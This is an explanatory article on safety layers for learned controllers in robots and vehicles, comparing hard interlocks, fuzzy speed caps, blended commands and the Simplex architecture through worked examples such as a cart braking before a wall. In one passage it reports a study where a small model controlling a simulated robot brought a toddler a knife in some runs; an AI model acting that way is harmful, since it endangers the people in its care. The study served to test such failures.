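# Fuzzy safety envelopes and hard interlocks for learned controllers in robots and vehicles

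## Learned controllers, interlocks and fuzzy rules

Fuzzy safety envelopes and hard interlocks are two ways to limit what a learned controller can make a robot or vehicle do. A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, trained to map sensor readings to commands. Engineers cannot check this mapping for every situation the machine may encounter, so they put a safety layer between the controller and the motors or brakes. This layer is not learned, and it can change or block commands.

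A safety layer can act abruptly, doing nothing until a reading crosses a threshold and then stopping the machine, or gradually, lowering the permitted speed or force as a person or obstacle comes nearer. Fuzzy logic, which computes with categories such as "close" that have no sharp boundary, is one of the older ways to build a gradual layer. A gradual layer avoids jolts and some needless stops, but it is harder to reason about than an abrupt one. Its guarantees are less obvious and depend on exactly what the designer has made gradual.

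Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training a network to be safe is not enough, because robots in open settings face a practically unlimited range of tasks and surroundings, which no test programme can cover beforehand. The worst failures are also rare, so the training data hardly contain them. Safety training improves typical behaviour, but when it fails, nothing stops an unsafe output from reaching the motors. Kim and colleagues therefore want a layer that the learned model cannot bypass.

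### What learned controllers can do in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoid robots, which sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long each took. At one bracket a minute, 96% would mean two or three failures an hour. The success rate does not measure danger, because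 a dropped bracket hurts nobody, but even this good performance is far below the reliability that people expect of brakes.

General-purpose language models can now also drive robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times before being scored on new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Success varied greatly by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in all the navigation episodes that didn't involve moving a package. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

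Learned controllers are improving quickly, so a safety layer tuned to the behavior of one controller could be out of date within a few months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot policy evaluation company Playground, tracks five benchmarks. In August 2026, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the tasks. By November, the best policy did so on 43% of them. In the year before August, that share had risen by only eight percentage points.

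Models that behave well in conversation do not reliably behave well when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, once as text and once in control of a simulated robot. In text the models were nearly always harmless. With the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates should not be taken as estimates for a home.

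A limit on speed or distance would not have stopped the robot from carrying the knife, because it could have done so slowly and far from every wall. Kim and colleagues make the same point about physical safety filters, which can prevent collisions and excessive force but cannot detect when the context makes handing over a knife dangerous. DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes both high-level reasoning about the meaning of an action and separate low-level subsystems for tasks such as collision avoidance. Interlocks and fuzzy envelopes belong to the low level.

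### The hard interlock and its guarantee

A hard interlock is a safety layer that forces a fixed safe action, such as a stop, once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Until then, it does not change any commands.

The F-16 fighter has a system that works on this principle, with a human in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without a model of why the pilot had stopped flying. For Hobbs and colleagues, the main attraction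 of the design is that engineers can verify the safety layer without analysing the primary controller, and need not repeat the work when that controller is replaced with a more complicated one.

The property that engineers try to prove about such a layer is forward invariance: a system that starts inside a safe set never leaves it. In symbols, with x(t) for the state of the machine at time t (its position, speed and so on) and S for the safe set,

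if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀.

The safe set S is usually smaller than it first appears. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but no braking can prevent a collision, so it is already outside S. An interlock that waits for the constraint to be violated acts too late, so its threshold must be set early enough for the stop to succeed.

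How far back depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and the guarantee is only as good as these are:

- **Sensor error.** The interlock acts on a reading. If the sensor can overstate a distance by 10 cm, the threshold must move out by 10 cm, and if a shelf hides the person altogether, no margin helps.
- **Reaction time.** The layer checks the state at intervals, and the brakes take time to bite. At 2 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 20 cm.
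- **Braking ability.** Motors and brakes have a maximum force, which a wet floor, a heavy load or a worn pad can reduce.
- **Everything else that moves.** A threshold calculated for a wall is too short for a person walking towards the robot.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, group such assumptions under the term "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system has to work. Within this domain, a robust guarantee covers every disturbance up to a stated bound, while a probabilistic guarantee keeps the chance of failure below a stated figure. Neither guarantee applies outside the domain. Hobbs and colleagues also state that a safety proof about a model is invalid once the real machine differs significantly from the model.

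Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a robot that never moves will never run into anything. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that ended up taking the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe gap in moderately busy traffic. A single fixed distance threshold has a milder form of the same problem. It must be large enough for the highest speed and the slipperiest floor, so it stops a slow robot on a dry floor much too early. Avoiding these early stops is a large part of the case for grading.

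### How a fuzzy controller turns a reading into a limit

Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed in his 1965 paper *Fuzzy Sets* that an object could belong to a class to some degree between 0 and 1. About ten years later, Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian in London used the idea to control a small steam engine with rules written in near-ordinary language. Engineers later used fuzzy rules to control cement kilns and, in 1987, the trains of the Sendai subway in Japan. The rules controlled those machines directly, whereas in a safety layer they restrict another controller.

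A fuzzy controller applies a fixed set of if-then rules over such categories and combines their results into one numerical output. The form Mamdani introduced calculates this output in five steps.

1. A membership function converts each reading into a degree. It might assign a distance of 1 m the degree 0.75 in the category "close".
2. Each rule combines its conditions. For "if the person is close *and* approaching fast, then the limit is low", the usual choice for "and" is the minimum. With 0.75 for "close" and 0.4 for "approaching fast", the rule fires at strength 0.4.
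3. The rule's conclusion is also a fuzzy category, a shape drawn over the range of possible outputs. The controller cuts that shape off at the height of the firing strength.
4. Aggregation lays the cut-off shapes of all the rules over one another and keeps the highest value at each point.
5. Centroid defuzzification takes the balance point of the resulting area, as if someone had cut it out of cardboard. Its position on the output axis is the command or limit.

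Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno published a simpler variant in 1985. Each rule's conclusion is a number or a linear formula in the readings, and the output is the average of these conclusions, weighted by firing strength. This variant is quicker to compute and easier to handle in proofs because it needs no shapes or balance point.

A two-rule example shows the difference. Take a mobile robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and these rules:

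- If the person is close, the speed limit is low.
- If the person is far, the speed limit is high.

Let the degree of "close" be 1 up to half a metre and fall in a straight line to 0 at 2.5 m, and let "far" be whatever remains. At a reading of 1 m, "close" has degree 0.75 and "far" 0.25. With Takagi-Sugeno conclusions of 0.2 m/s for "low" and 1.5 m/s for "high", the limit is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.525 m/s.

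For the Mamdani version, draw "low" as a triangle from 0 to 0.4 m/s and "high" as a triangle from 1.3 to 1.7 m/s, each with its peak in the middle. Cutting them at 0.75 and 0.25 leaves areas of 0.1875 and 0.0875, and the balance point lies at

(0.1875 × 0.2 + 0.0875 × 1.5) / 0.275 ≈ 0.61 m/s.

For the same reading, the same two English sentences permit a speed about a sixth higher under one method than under the other. The wording of a rule base does not settle its behaviour, so a reviewer's approval of the wording alone provides little assurance.

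Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with racing drones in *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*. Their rules favored high speed far from a gate and low speed near it, and they used the output as a training reward, not as a safety layer. With the same rules, the Mamdani method gave a smooth surface and the Sugeno method gave one with visible flat regions. On the hardest course, the Mamdani version had the highest average success rate, above 90%, and varied least between training runs. On the middle course, the reward without fuzzy rules did slightly better than either fuzzy version.

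The centroid method can also keep a robot moving when it should stop. Suppose the designer adds a category "stop" that peaks at zero speed and fades out at 0.4 m/s. Even when the "stop" rule fires alone and at full strength, the centroid of that shape is at 0.13 m/s, so the robot keeps creeping forward. A Takagi-Sugeno rule with the conclusion 0 avoids this problem, but the designer has to include one. The two rules above never bring the limit below 0.2 m/s under either method, so a robot that obeyed them perfectly could still roll slowly into the person.

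The grading makes the speed limit insensitive to small errors in the distance reading. An interlock with a 1 m threshold permits 1.5 m/s at a reading of 1.01 m and no motion at 0.99 m. The Takagi-Sugeno limit changes by 0.013 m/s between those two readings.

### Degrees, probabilities and testing

Unlike a probability, a membership degree describes how well a word fits. In the example, the person is known to be 1 m away, and 0.75 is the degree to which that distance counts as "close". A 75% probability that someone is standing in the robot's path expresses uncertainty about whether anyone is there. The robot should stop if someone is there and may go at full speed if the path is clear, so a compromise of 0.525 m/s may suit neither case.

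The confusion matters in practice because a membership function does not account for sensor error. If the reading of 1 m could be wrong by ±30 cm, the correct Takagi-Sugeno limit lies anywhere between 0.33 and 0.72 m/s, but the controller will output 0.525 m/s regardless. The designer still has to subtract the worst-case error from the reading first, exactly as for an interlock, even though the soft edge of "close" can look like a safety margin.

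A fuzzy controller with fixed rules and fixed membership functions is deterministic, so the same readings always give the same number. In the example, the speed limit is constant up to half a metre, rises steadily by 0.65 m/s per metre until 2.5 m, and is constant beyond that. Testing it every centimetre from 0 to 5 m takes 501 evaluations, and the limit cannot change by more than 0.0065 m/s between neighbouring points, so the test establishes how it behaves across the whole range. A learned controller that takes in even a tiny grey-scale image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, has too many possible inputs to test this way, since their number has more than 24,000 digits.

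This advantage can be lost if the rules or membership functions adapt while the machine is running, since the function in use is then no longer the one that was tested. It can also be lost if a neural network estimates the distance from a camera, because the rule base, though still predictable, then receives an unpredictable input. An interlock fed by the same camera has the same weakness.

### A cap, a mixture or a moving threshold

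"Fuzzy safety layer" can refer to three quite different designs, and an argument for one often fails for another.

A graded cap is an upper limit on speed or force that tightens continuously as danger grows and applies regardless of what the learned controller commands. The motors receive the smaller of the commanded speed and the limit. In the Takagi-Sugeno example, the limit at 1 m is 0.525 m/s, so commands of 1.5 m/s and 4 m/s are both reduced to that speed. Forward invariance can therefore be proved without analysing the learned controller, provided that the cap reaches zero early enough and the machine can slow down as fast as the cap falls. Barrier functions serve the same purpose but use different mathematics, limiting how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set.

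A blended command is an average of the learned controller's command and a safe one, weighted here by the membership degree. The safe command often comes from a backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, and takes over or contributes when the learned one becomes dangerous. At 1 m, with weight 0.75 on a safe command of zero, a request for 1.5 m/s becomes 0.375 m/s, which is more cautious than the cap. A request for 4 m/s becomes 1 m/s, nearly twice what the cap allows. Unless something else limits the commands that go into it, the blend is therefore more cautious than the cap with a sensible controller but less cautious with a broken one, which is the reverse of what a safety device should do. Averaging steering commands can be worse, because the average of swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle is driving straight ahead.

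Smoothing can also weaken a machine's response. Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways of keeping a command u between −1 and 1. Hard clamping replaces values outside that range with the nearest bound and leaves the rest unchanged. Smooth clamping passes the command through a curve such as tanh(u), which never exceeds the bounds but turns a command of 1 into 0.76. On a brake, the smooth version would deliver only about three quarters of the force when the controller commanded full braking.

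The last design varies the stopping threshold gradually but keeps the stop itself all-or-nothing, as in any hard interlock. A warehouse robot might stop at 1 m on a dry floor and at 2 m on a wet one, with fuzzy rules setting the distance at 1.5 m when the floor is half wet. The safety guarantee holds if the distance is always at least what the robot needs under current conditions. Rules that only lengthen a fixed worst-case distance cannot weaken the interlock, but they do not reduce needless stops either. Reducing those stops requires shortening the distance when conditions look good, which makes safety depend on the wetness reading as well as on the distance.

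## A cart approaching a wall: crisp stop, graded cap and blended command

A simple example shows how differently these designs behave. A cart rolls straight towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can decelerate it at 4 m/s². It must stop before it crosses a line on the floor in front of the wall, and a sensor measures the distance d to that line. A learned controller drives the cart. The controller may be broken, so the safety layer has to handle one that commands full acceleration all the way to the wall.

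The cart is hypothetical, and all its figures are calculated from these assumptions, with brakes that respond instantly.

### How much room each design needs

In fuzzy logic, a boundary with no in-between is called crisp. The crisp stop is a hard interlock that applies the full brakes once d falls to a threshold. With V for the approach speed and a for the braking, the cart takes V/a seconds to stop and moves at V/2 on average while it does so. It therefore covers

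(V/2) × (V/a) = V²/2a = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m,

and the threshold must lie at least that far from the line.

The graded cap in this example is a ramp. It allows the full 2 m/s until the cart is within a distance w of the line, and from there it falls in a straight line to zero:

v_max(d) = V × d/w.

For every metre the cart advances inside the ramp, the cap drops by V/w. A cart at speed v advances v metres each second, so to keep to the cap it has to slow down at a rate of v × V/w. This rate is highest at the outer edge, where v = V, and the brakes cannot deliver more than a:

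V²/w ≤ a, so w ≥ V²/a = 2²/4 = 1.0 m.

The ramp needs twice the room because it uses the brakes fully only at its outer edge. Halfway down, at 1 m/s, the cart brakes at just 2 m/s². The ramp also takes longer. With the crisp design, the cart covers the last metre in 0.75 seconds, whereas on the ramp it takes 2.3 seconds to come within a centimetre of the line and in theory never reaches it. A ramp of the minimum width jolts the load as much as the crisp stop does, since the braking jumps from nothing to 4 m/s² at the outer edge. Halving the jolt requires a ramp 2 m long.

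If the ramp width w is below 1.0 m, the cart can exceed its cap, but it crosses the line only if w is below 0.5 m. With w = 0.75 m, the cart exceeds the cap for a while despite braking as hard as it can, and gets back down to it 0.375 m from the line. For any width under 1.0 m, a proof of forward invariance therefore cannot start from the statement that the cart always keeps to its cap.

The extra length comes from using a straight ramp, not from grading itself. Hobbs and colleagues derive the highest speed from which a car can still stop before a wall. With the cart's brakes, that speed is √(2ad), which is 2 m/s at 0.5 m and 1 m/s at 12.5 cm. A cap that followed this curve would require steady braking at 4 m/s² and need only 0.5 m, the same distance as the crisp stop. It would also leave no margin for sensor error.

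### A jittery sensor

Near the crisp threshold, a 2 cm jump in the distance reading can switch the permitted speed between 0 and 2 m/s, but the same jump changes the graded cap by only 0.04 m/s on its 1 m ramp.

Control engineers say that a layer chatters when it switches back and forth rapidly. Levant (2010) discusses the problem in sliding-mode control, a method that reacts immediately and forcefully to any deviation from a chosen constraint. In theory, such a controller switches infinitely fast. In real machines, measurement noise, delays and the unmodelled dynamics of sensors and motors can turn the switching into dangerous vibration. Hobbs and colleagues describe milder effects in safety layers, such as worn actuators, interruptions to on-board equipment and passengers who dislike a car that only brakes at full force.

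Chatter also lengthens the cart's stopping distance. If the layer checks the sensor 100 times a second, a single false reading that releases the brakes at 2 m/s lets the cart roll 2 cm without braking. A threshold at exactly 0.5 m leaves no margin for this, so the cart crosses the line at 0.4 m/s, even if the learned controller only lets it coast during that hundredth of a second.

The usual crisp remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching on and off. The cart might brake at a reading of 0.5 m and release the brakes only when the reading exceeds 0.6 m. If readings can be wrong by 2 cm in either direction, two readings at the same spot differ by at most 4 cm, so the 10 cm gap rules out chatter from noise. After braking, the cart has to back away before it can drive on.

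Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prove a limit on switching for a related problem. Their supervisor chooses among several controllers for a machine whose properties it doesn't fully know. It keeps an error score for each candidate and switches only when the score of the one in use exceeds the lowest score by a fraction h. With m candidates and scores that only grow, the number of switches over any period is at most

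1 + m + m × log(G)/log(1 + h),

where G is the ratio of a score at the end of the period to the lowest score at its start. For two candidates and tenfold growth, this works out at 51 switches with h = 10% and 14 with h = 50%.

A minimum waiting time between switches would also prevent chatter, but Hespanha and colleagues note that the controller in charge may perform unacceptably badly before the next switch is allowed. If the cart had to wait a quarter of a second before braking again, it would travel half a metre, its entire braking distance. Hysteresis in an interlock should therefore delay only the release. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system does this with a latch, which holds the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

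Smoothing does not always cure chatter either. *Chattering in sliding mode control systems with boundary layer approximation* examines the common practice of replacing a switch with a continuous function over a narrow band. When the machine has dynamics that the model omits, this removes chatter only if the function's slope is low enough, which may worsen performance. A ramp 4 cm wide in front of the cart would be continuous, but a 2 cm error would still change the speed cap by 1 m/s. A designer who only wants to stop the chatter can therefore add hysteresis to the crisp stop and keep the shorter braking zone.

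### A sensor that reads too far

Noise goes up and down, but a bias persists. Let the sensor read 10 cm too far, perhaps because someone mounted it badly. The crisp design now starts braking at a true distance of 0.4 m. Braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so at the line

v² = V² − 2 × a × 0.4 = 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, which gives v = 0.89 m/s.

When the cart on the ramp reaches the line, its sensor still reads 10 cm, so the cap allows 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, which is 0.04 for this cart and 0.8 for the crisp design. If the wall stands directly behind the line, the crisp design hits it with twenty times the energy.

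The ramp does not correct the error. With no wall in the way, both carts would stop 10 cm past the line. But the cart on the ramp is already moving slowly when the error starts to matter.

The comparison is also unfair, because the ramp had 1.0 m of room and the crisp stop had 0.5 m. A good part of the twentyfold gain therefore comes from the extra margin. Given the same 1.0 m, the crisp stop starts braking at a true distance of 0.9 m and comes to rest 40 cm before the line. With equal room, the ramp never gives a lower impact speed for a bias of b metres, up to 1 m. The ramp crosses the line with v² = 4b², while the crisp stop doesn't cross until b exceeds 0.5 m, and then does so with v² = 8b − 4. Once both cross, v² is higher for the ramp by 4(1 − b)², which is never negative.

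With an accurate sensor, the crisp stop at 1.0 m halts the cart 0.5 m before the line, which is too far away if the cart has to load something there. A stepped design can recover that space without grading. It starts braking to 0.2 m/s at a reading of 0.6 m, creeps forward, and stops just short of the line.

| Design | Braking starts at a reading of | Stops with accurate sensor | Speed at line, 10 cm bias | 20 cm bias | 30 cm bias |
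|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp stop | 0.5 m | at the line | 0.89 m/s | 1.26 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Crisp stop, extra margin | 1.0 m | 0.5 m short | does not cross | does not cross | does not cross |
| Two crisp steps | 0.6 m | at the line | 0.20 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 1.26 m/s |
| Straight ramp | 1.0 m | at the line | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Curved cap, √(2ad) | 0.5 m | at the line | 0.89 m/s | 1.26 m/s | 1.55 m/s |

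The stepped design matches the ramp for a bias of 10 cm, the error its designer had in mind, and needs only 0.6 m to do so. With a bias of 20 cm, it is more than twice as fast as the ramp. The curved cap does no better than the plain crisp stop, even though it is graded throughout. The ramp's advantage is therefore narrower than the factor of twenty suggests. It lets the cart work close to the line, and an error larger than planned for makes the outcome worse in proportion rather than suddenly.

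Roboticists have long made roughly this case for fuzzy control. Saffiotti's (1997) survey, *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, credits fuzzy controllers with smooth movement and graceful degradation when sensor data are wrong, because they interpolate, so similar readings lead to similar actions. The survey also notes that a controller written without a mathematical model of the machine has no guarantee beyond testing, although tools exist for proving stability when a model is available. Interpolation also gives only limited protection against sensor errors. One of the first fuzzy vehicles, a model car that Michio Sugeno and a colleague built in 1985, followed a walled track at 1.7 cm per second, and its builders noted that it did not handle sensor errors well.

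### Why blending fails to stop the cart

A blended command grades the share of control that each controller has, leaving the speed itself without a limit. Let the learned controller ask for +4 m/s² throughout, and let a backup controller ask for full braking, −4 m/s². The backup's weight rises in a straight line from 0 at the outer edge of the ramp to 1 at the line, so at distance d it is 1 − d/w. The acceleration that reaches the motors is

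(d/w) × 4 + (1 − d/w) × (−4) = 4 × (2d/w − 1).

This acceleration is +4 m/s² at the outer edge, zero halfway, and −4 m/s² at the line. The cart speeds up over the first half of the ramp and slows down over the second. Because the acceleration averages zero over the distance, v² is the same at the line as at the edge, and the cart reaches the line at 2 m/s.

The cart reaches the line at its entry speed whatever the ramp width w, be it 1 m, 10 m or 100 m. A wider ramp only lets it go faster on the way. Halfway along, it is moving at 2.45 m/s on a 1 m ramp and 4.9 m/s on a 10 m ramp. The backup has complete control only at the line, where it brakes as hard as it can, which is half a metre too late.

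The calculation assumes the motors can exceed 2 m/s. If they can't, the cart does not speed up in the outer half, and it reaches the line at 1.41 m/s on a 1 m ramp. It then needs a 2 m ramp to stop in time, four times the distance the crisp stop needs.

How well a blend works depends on what the learned controller asks for. If it asks for a constant acceleration U and nothing else limits the speed, the ramp must be at least

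w = V²/(a − U)

long. A controller that only coasts (U = 0) needs 1.0 m, the same as the graded cap. At U = 2 m/s² the figure is 2 m, at 3 m/s² it is 4 m, and at 4 m/s² no length is enough. A designer who tested the blend with a well-behaved controller would find it as good as the cap, and the tests would say nothing about the broken one.

The formula for the cap, V × d/w, does not contain U. Whenever the cart reaches its permitted speed, the layer brakes as hard as the ramp requires, whether the learned controller commands coasting or acceleration. The cap therefore holds against any command, unlike a blend. Hobbs and colleagues mention interpolation between the two controllers near the boundary as one of several heuristics against chatter. On the cart, blending the commands this way would remove the chatter but also the guarantee that the cart stops before the wall.

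One fix is to finish the blend early, so that the backup's weight reaches 1 half a metre before the line. The cart then leaves the blending zone at 2 m/s, and the full brakes stop it in the remaining 0.5 m. This works as long as the learned controller cannot accelerate the cart harder than the brakes can slow it. With motors capable of 6 m/s², the cart would leave a 1 m blending zone at 2.45 m/s and need 0.75 m to stop, which is more than the 0.5 m available. Applying the graded cap after the blend is more robust, because the cap then limits the final command for safety and the averaging affects only comfort. The layer can also check at run time whether the mixed command still leaves room to stop.

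### Averaging left and right

When the two controllers steer to opposite sides of an obstacle, unequal weights do little to keep the averaged command from hitting it. Suppose a pillar stands 1 m ahead and the centre of the cart must pass at least 30 cm to one side of it. The learned controller steers 20° to the left and the backup 20° to the right. Either command alone moves the cart 36 cm sideways over that metre, which is enough. The averaged command clears the pillar only if one controller has at least about 92% of the weight.

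Engineers know this problem well from machines that people and software steer together. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes a weighted average of the person's and machine's commands as the de facto standard. Powered wheelchairs commonly use it. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), designers set the weights by rules of thumb such as confidence in the robot's planned path, smoothness or the operator's reliability. Trautman reports a proof that the average can turn two safe commands into a collision, even among stationary obstacles, and adds that it is hard to predict when this will happen. The average treats each party as having only one possible plan, so it can't represent that the pillar can be passed on either side but not through the middle.

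The same fault can occur inside a fuzzy controller. *Behavior based Navigation of Mobile Robot* gives the example of a robot with one set of rules for avoiding obstacles and another for reaching its goal. The first calls for a right turn, the second for a left turn, and the compromise sends the robot forward into the obstacle. A single set of rules can also fail this way. If "left" and "right" both score highly, the fuzzy output has two humps with a valley between them, and its centroid, or balance point, can lie in the valley. Yen and Pfluger, in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*, met this problem when they combined a robot's desired directions with the directions its sensor readings allowed. The centroid could fall on a heading that was neither strongly desired nor strongly allowed.

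Yen and Pfluger repaired it by splitting the output into its humps and taking the centroid of the largest one. This commits the robot to one side, but if the humps are nearly equal, a little noise can make it switch sides, so the choice then needs hysteresis like any other switch. Saffiotti lists other repairs from the same period. Some designers required rules that never produce two humps, or stated in advance which behaviour dominates in a conflict. One group let the robot compute the bad value but reported it to a higher-level planner, which broke the tie.

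A guard could also discard unsafe commands before the averaging. Trautman accepts that this works in simple cases. If a startled driver wrenches the wheel of a car that is already driving itself safely, a plain average puts the car on an unsafe path, and a guard prevents that. But in another of Trautman's thought experiments, the guard does harm. An operator hears a lift arriving and steers a robot towards the waiting crowd, knowing the people are about to move. The guard rejects the command as unsafe, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd while the people enter the lift.

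Trautman's own method finds the most probable combination of what the operator, the machine and everything around them will do next, then follows that plan, so it can choose one side of the pillar. The plan is optimal relative to a joint probability model of all these parties, which engineers have to approximate because nobody knows it in advance. That is a heavy requirement for a safety layer, which is supposed to be simpler than the controller it supervises. A fixed rule such as "if both sides are open, pass on the right" is cruder but much easier to check.

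### A fuzzy brake that never brakes fully

The centroid method, which can leave a robot creeping when it should stop, can also keep a brake from engaging fully. Let a fuzzy controller set the cart's brakes on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the designer draw the category "full brake" as a triangle that starts at 0.5 and rises to its peak at 1. The rule "if the line is very close, brake fully" fires alone and at full strength. The triangle's balance point lies two-thirds of the way from the thin end to the peak, so the output is

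0.5 + (2/3) × 0.5 = 0.83.

The cart brakes at 3.33 m/s² instead of 4. It needs 0.6 m to stop, but the brakes come on only 0.5 m before the line, so it crosses the line at 0.82 m/s.

The cause is a general limit on the centroid. *Action aggregation and defuzzification in Mamdani-type fuzzy systems* (Pham and Castellani, 2002) shows that the centroid can never get closer to the ends of its range than the balance points of the two outermost categories. Pham and Castellani consider this mostly desirable when the rules are only approximate, because it avoids extreme responses under uncertainty. That is sensible for a controller that regulates a kiln, but in an emergency stop the designer wants the extreme response.

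Narrowing the "full brake" triangle to run from 0.95 to 1 raises its output to 0.983 and reduces the cart's overshoot to less than a centimetre. However, the ordinary centroid weights each category by its area, so a narrow category loses influence when another rule also fires. Pham and Castellani calculate that a category with four times the area of another needs a firing strength of only 0.13 to pull the output halfway towards itself, even when the smaller one fires at full strength. In the cart, a broad category such as "brake gently" could therefore halve the effect of "full brake" even when its own rule barely applied.

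They recommend the height method, which reduces each category to its balance point and then averages these points, weighted by firing strength and ignoring area. When they made the outermost categories ten times narrower, the output of this method stayed almost exactly on the intended straight line, while the ordinary centroid gave a nearly flat response with a sharp step at each end. With the height method, however, the designer can no longer tune the output by changing the relative sizes of the shapes.

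To reach the end of the range exactly, the designer can replace the triangle with the single value 1, as in a Takagi-Sugeno rule. Pham and Castellani object that this prevents the designer from shaping how a rule's output varies with its strength, but an emergency brake has little need for that. Even with this change, the brakes come on fully only if no other rule fires, because the controller still averages the rules' outputs. "Full brake" must therefore be the only rule that applies in a zone next to the line, and this zone must be at least as long as the braking distance.

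Another way is to replace the centroid with "largest of maximum", an option in MathWorks' fuzzy-logic software. This method returns the highest output value among those with the greatest membership. With the triangle above, it gives 1 whenever "full brake" is the strongest category. But methods that use only the maximum ignore every weaker rule, and Pham and Castellani note that the output of such methods moves in steps, like that of a relay with several positions. A brake controlled this way is crisp again and needs hysteresis at each step.

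## Switching and blending around neural network controllers

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student pilot, deliberately acts as late as it can, and with full force. By the time it took over, a cockpit warning had sounded and the student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, was radioing a third order to recover. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last proved critical in getting pilots to accept the system. Pilots can switch it off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

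A 1995 study measured how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The engineers compared these starting times with the last moment at which a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before that moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

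A system that intervenes this late has to respond at full strength. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when an alert pilot might still be diving on purpose. The F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, which engineers could verify beforehand and pilots know from training. Pilots can adjust only the threshold. The "norm" setting keeps an adequate buffer above the terrain, and the "min" setting shrinks it for low flying, which reduces protection.

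### The Simplex architecture and its proof

The F-16 system is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade a working machine's control software. An unverified primary controller, now often a neural network, normally drives the machine. A decision module checks each command and switches to a trusted backup controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this design because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

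The switching condition depends on the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Let x be the current state, u the command that the network proposes, and f(x, u) the state one control period later. The decision module applies

u if f(x, u) is in R, and the backup's command b(x) otherwise.

The proof requires that R contain no unsafe states and that the backup never leave R, so f(x, b(x)) is in R whenever x is. Suppose the machine is in R now. If the module lets u through, it has already checked that the next state is in R. If it switches to the backup, the next state is in R because the backup never leaves it. The same argument applies to every later step, so R is forward invariant regardless of where u came from.

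Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a concrete case, a small simulated rover whose backup starts by braking at 1.6 m/s². At speed v, the rover's state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least

0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 metres

away. The first term is a fixed safety gap, the second is the braking distance, and the last allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. The rover needs 41 cm at its top speed of 0.8 m/s but only 26 cm at half that speed. The threshold thus varies continuously while the braking stays all-or-nothing, and the designers needed no fuzzy rules for this.

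### What breaks the proof

Each of the following removes the guarantee, even if the decision module works exactly as designed:

- The machine starts outside R, for example because someone switches the layer on when the rover is already too close to a wall.
- Nobody has verified the backup. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that many papers simply assume a correct backup, and that skipping this step forfeits all the safety guarantees.
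- The measured state or the model f is wrong by more than the designer allowed for, as with any interlock. Unlike most of this work, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, where errors in the measured state can arise.
- Something unsafe happens between two checks. A car could pass through a thin barrier and be in a permitted position again at the next check.
- The check takes longer than the control period.

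A failed sensor can make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 with a faulty navigation system, where the collision system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The collision system therefore does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot loses its protection.

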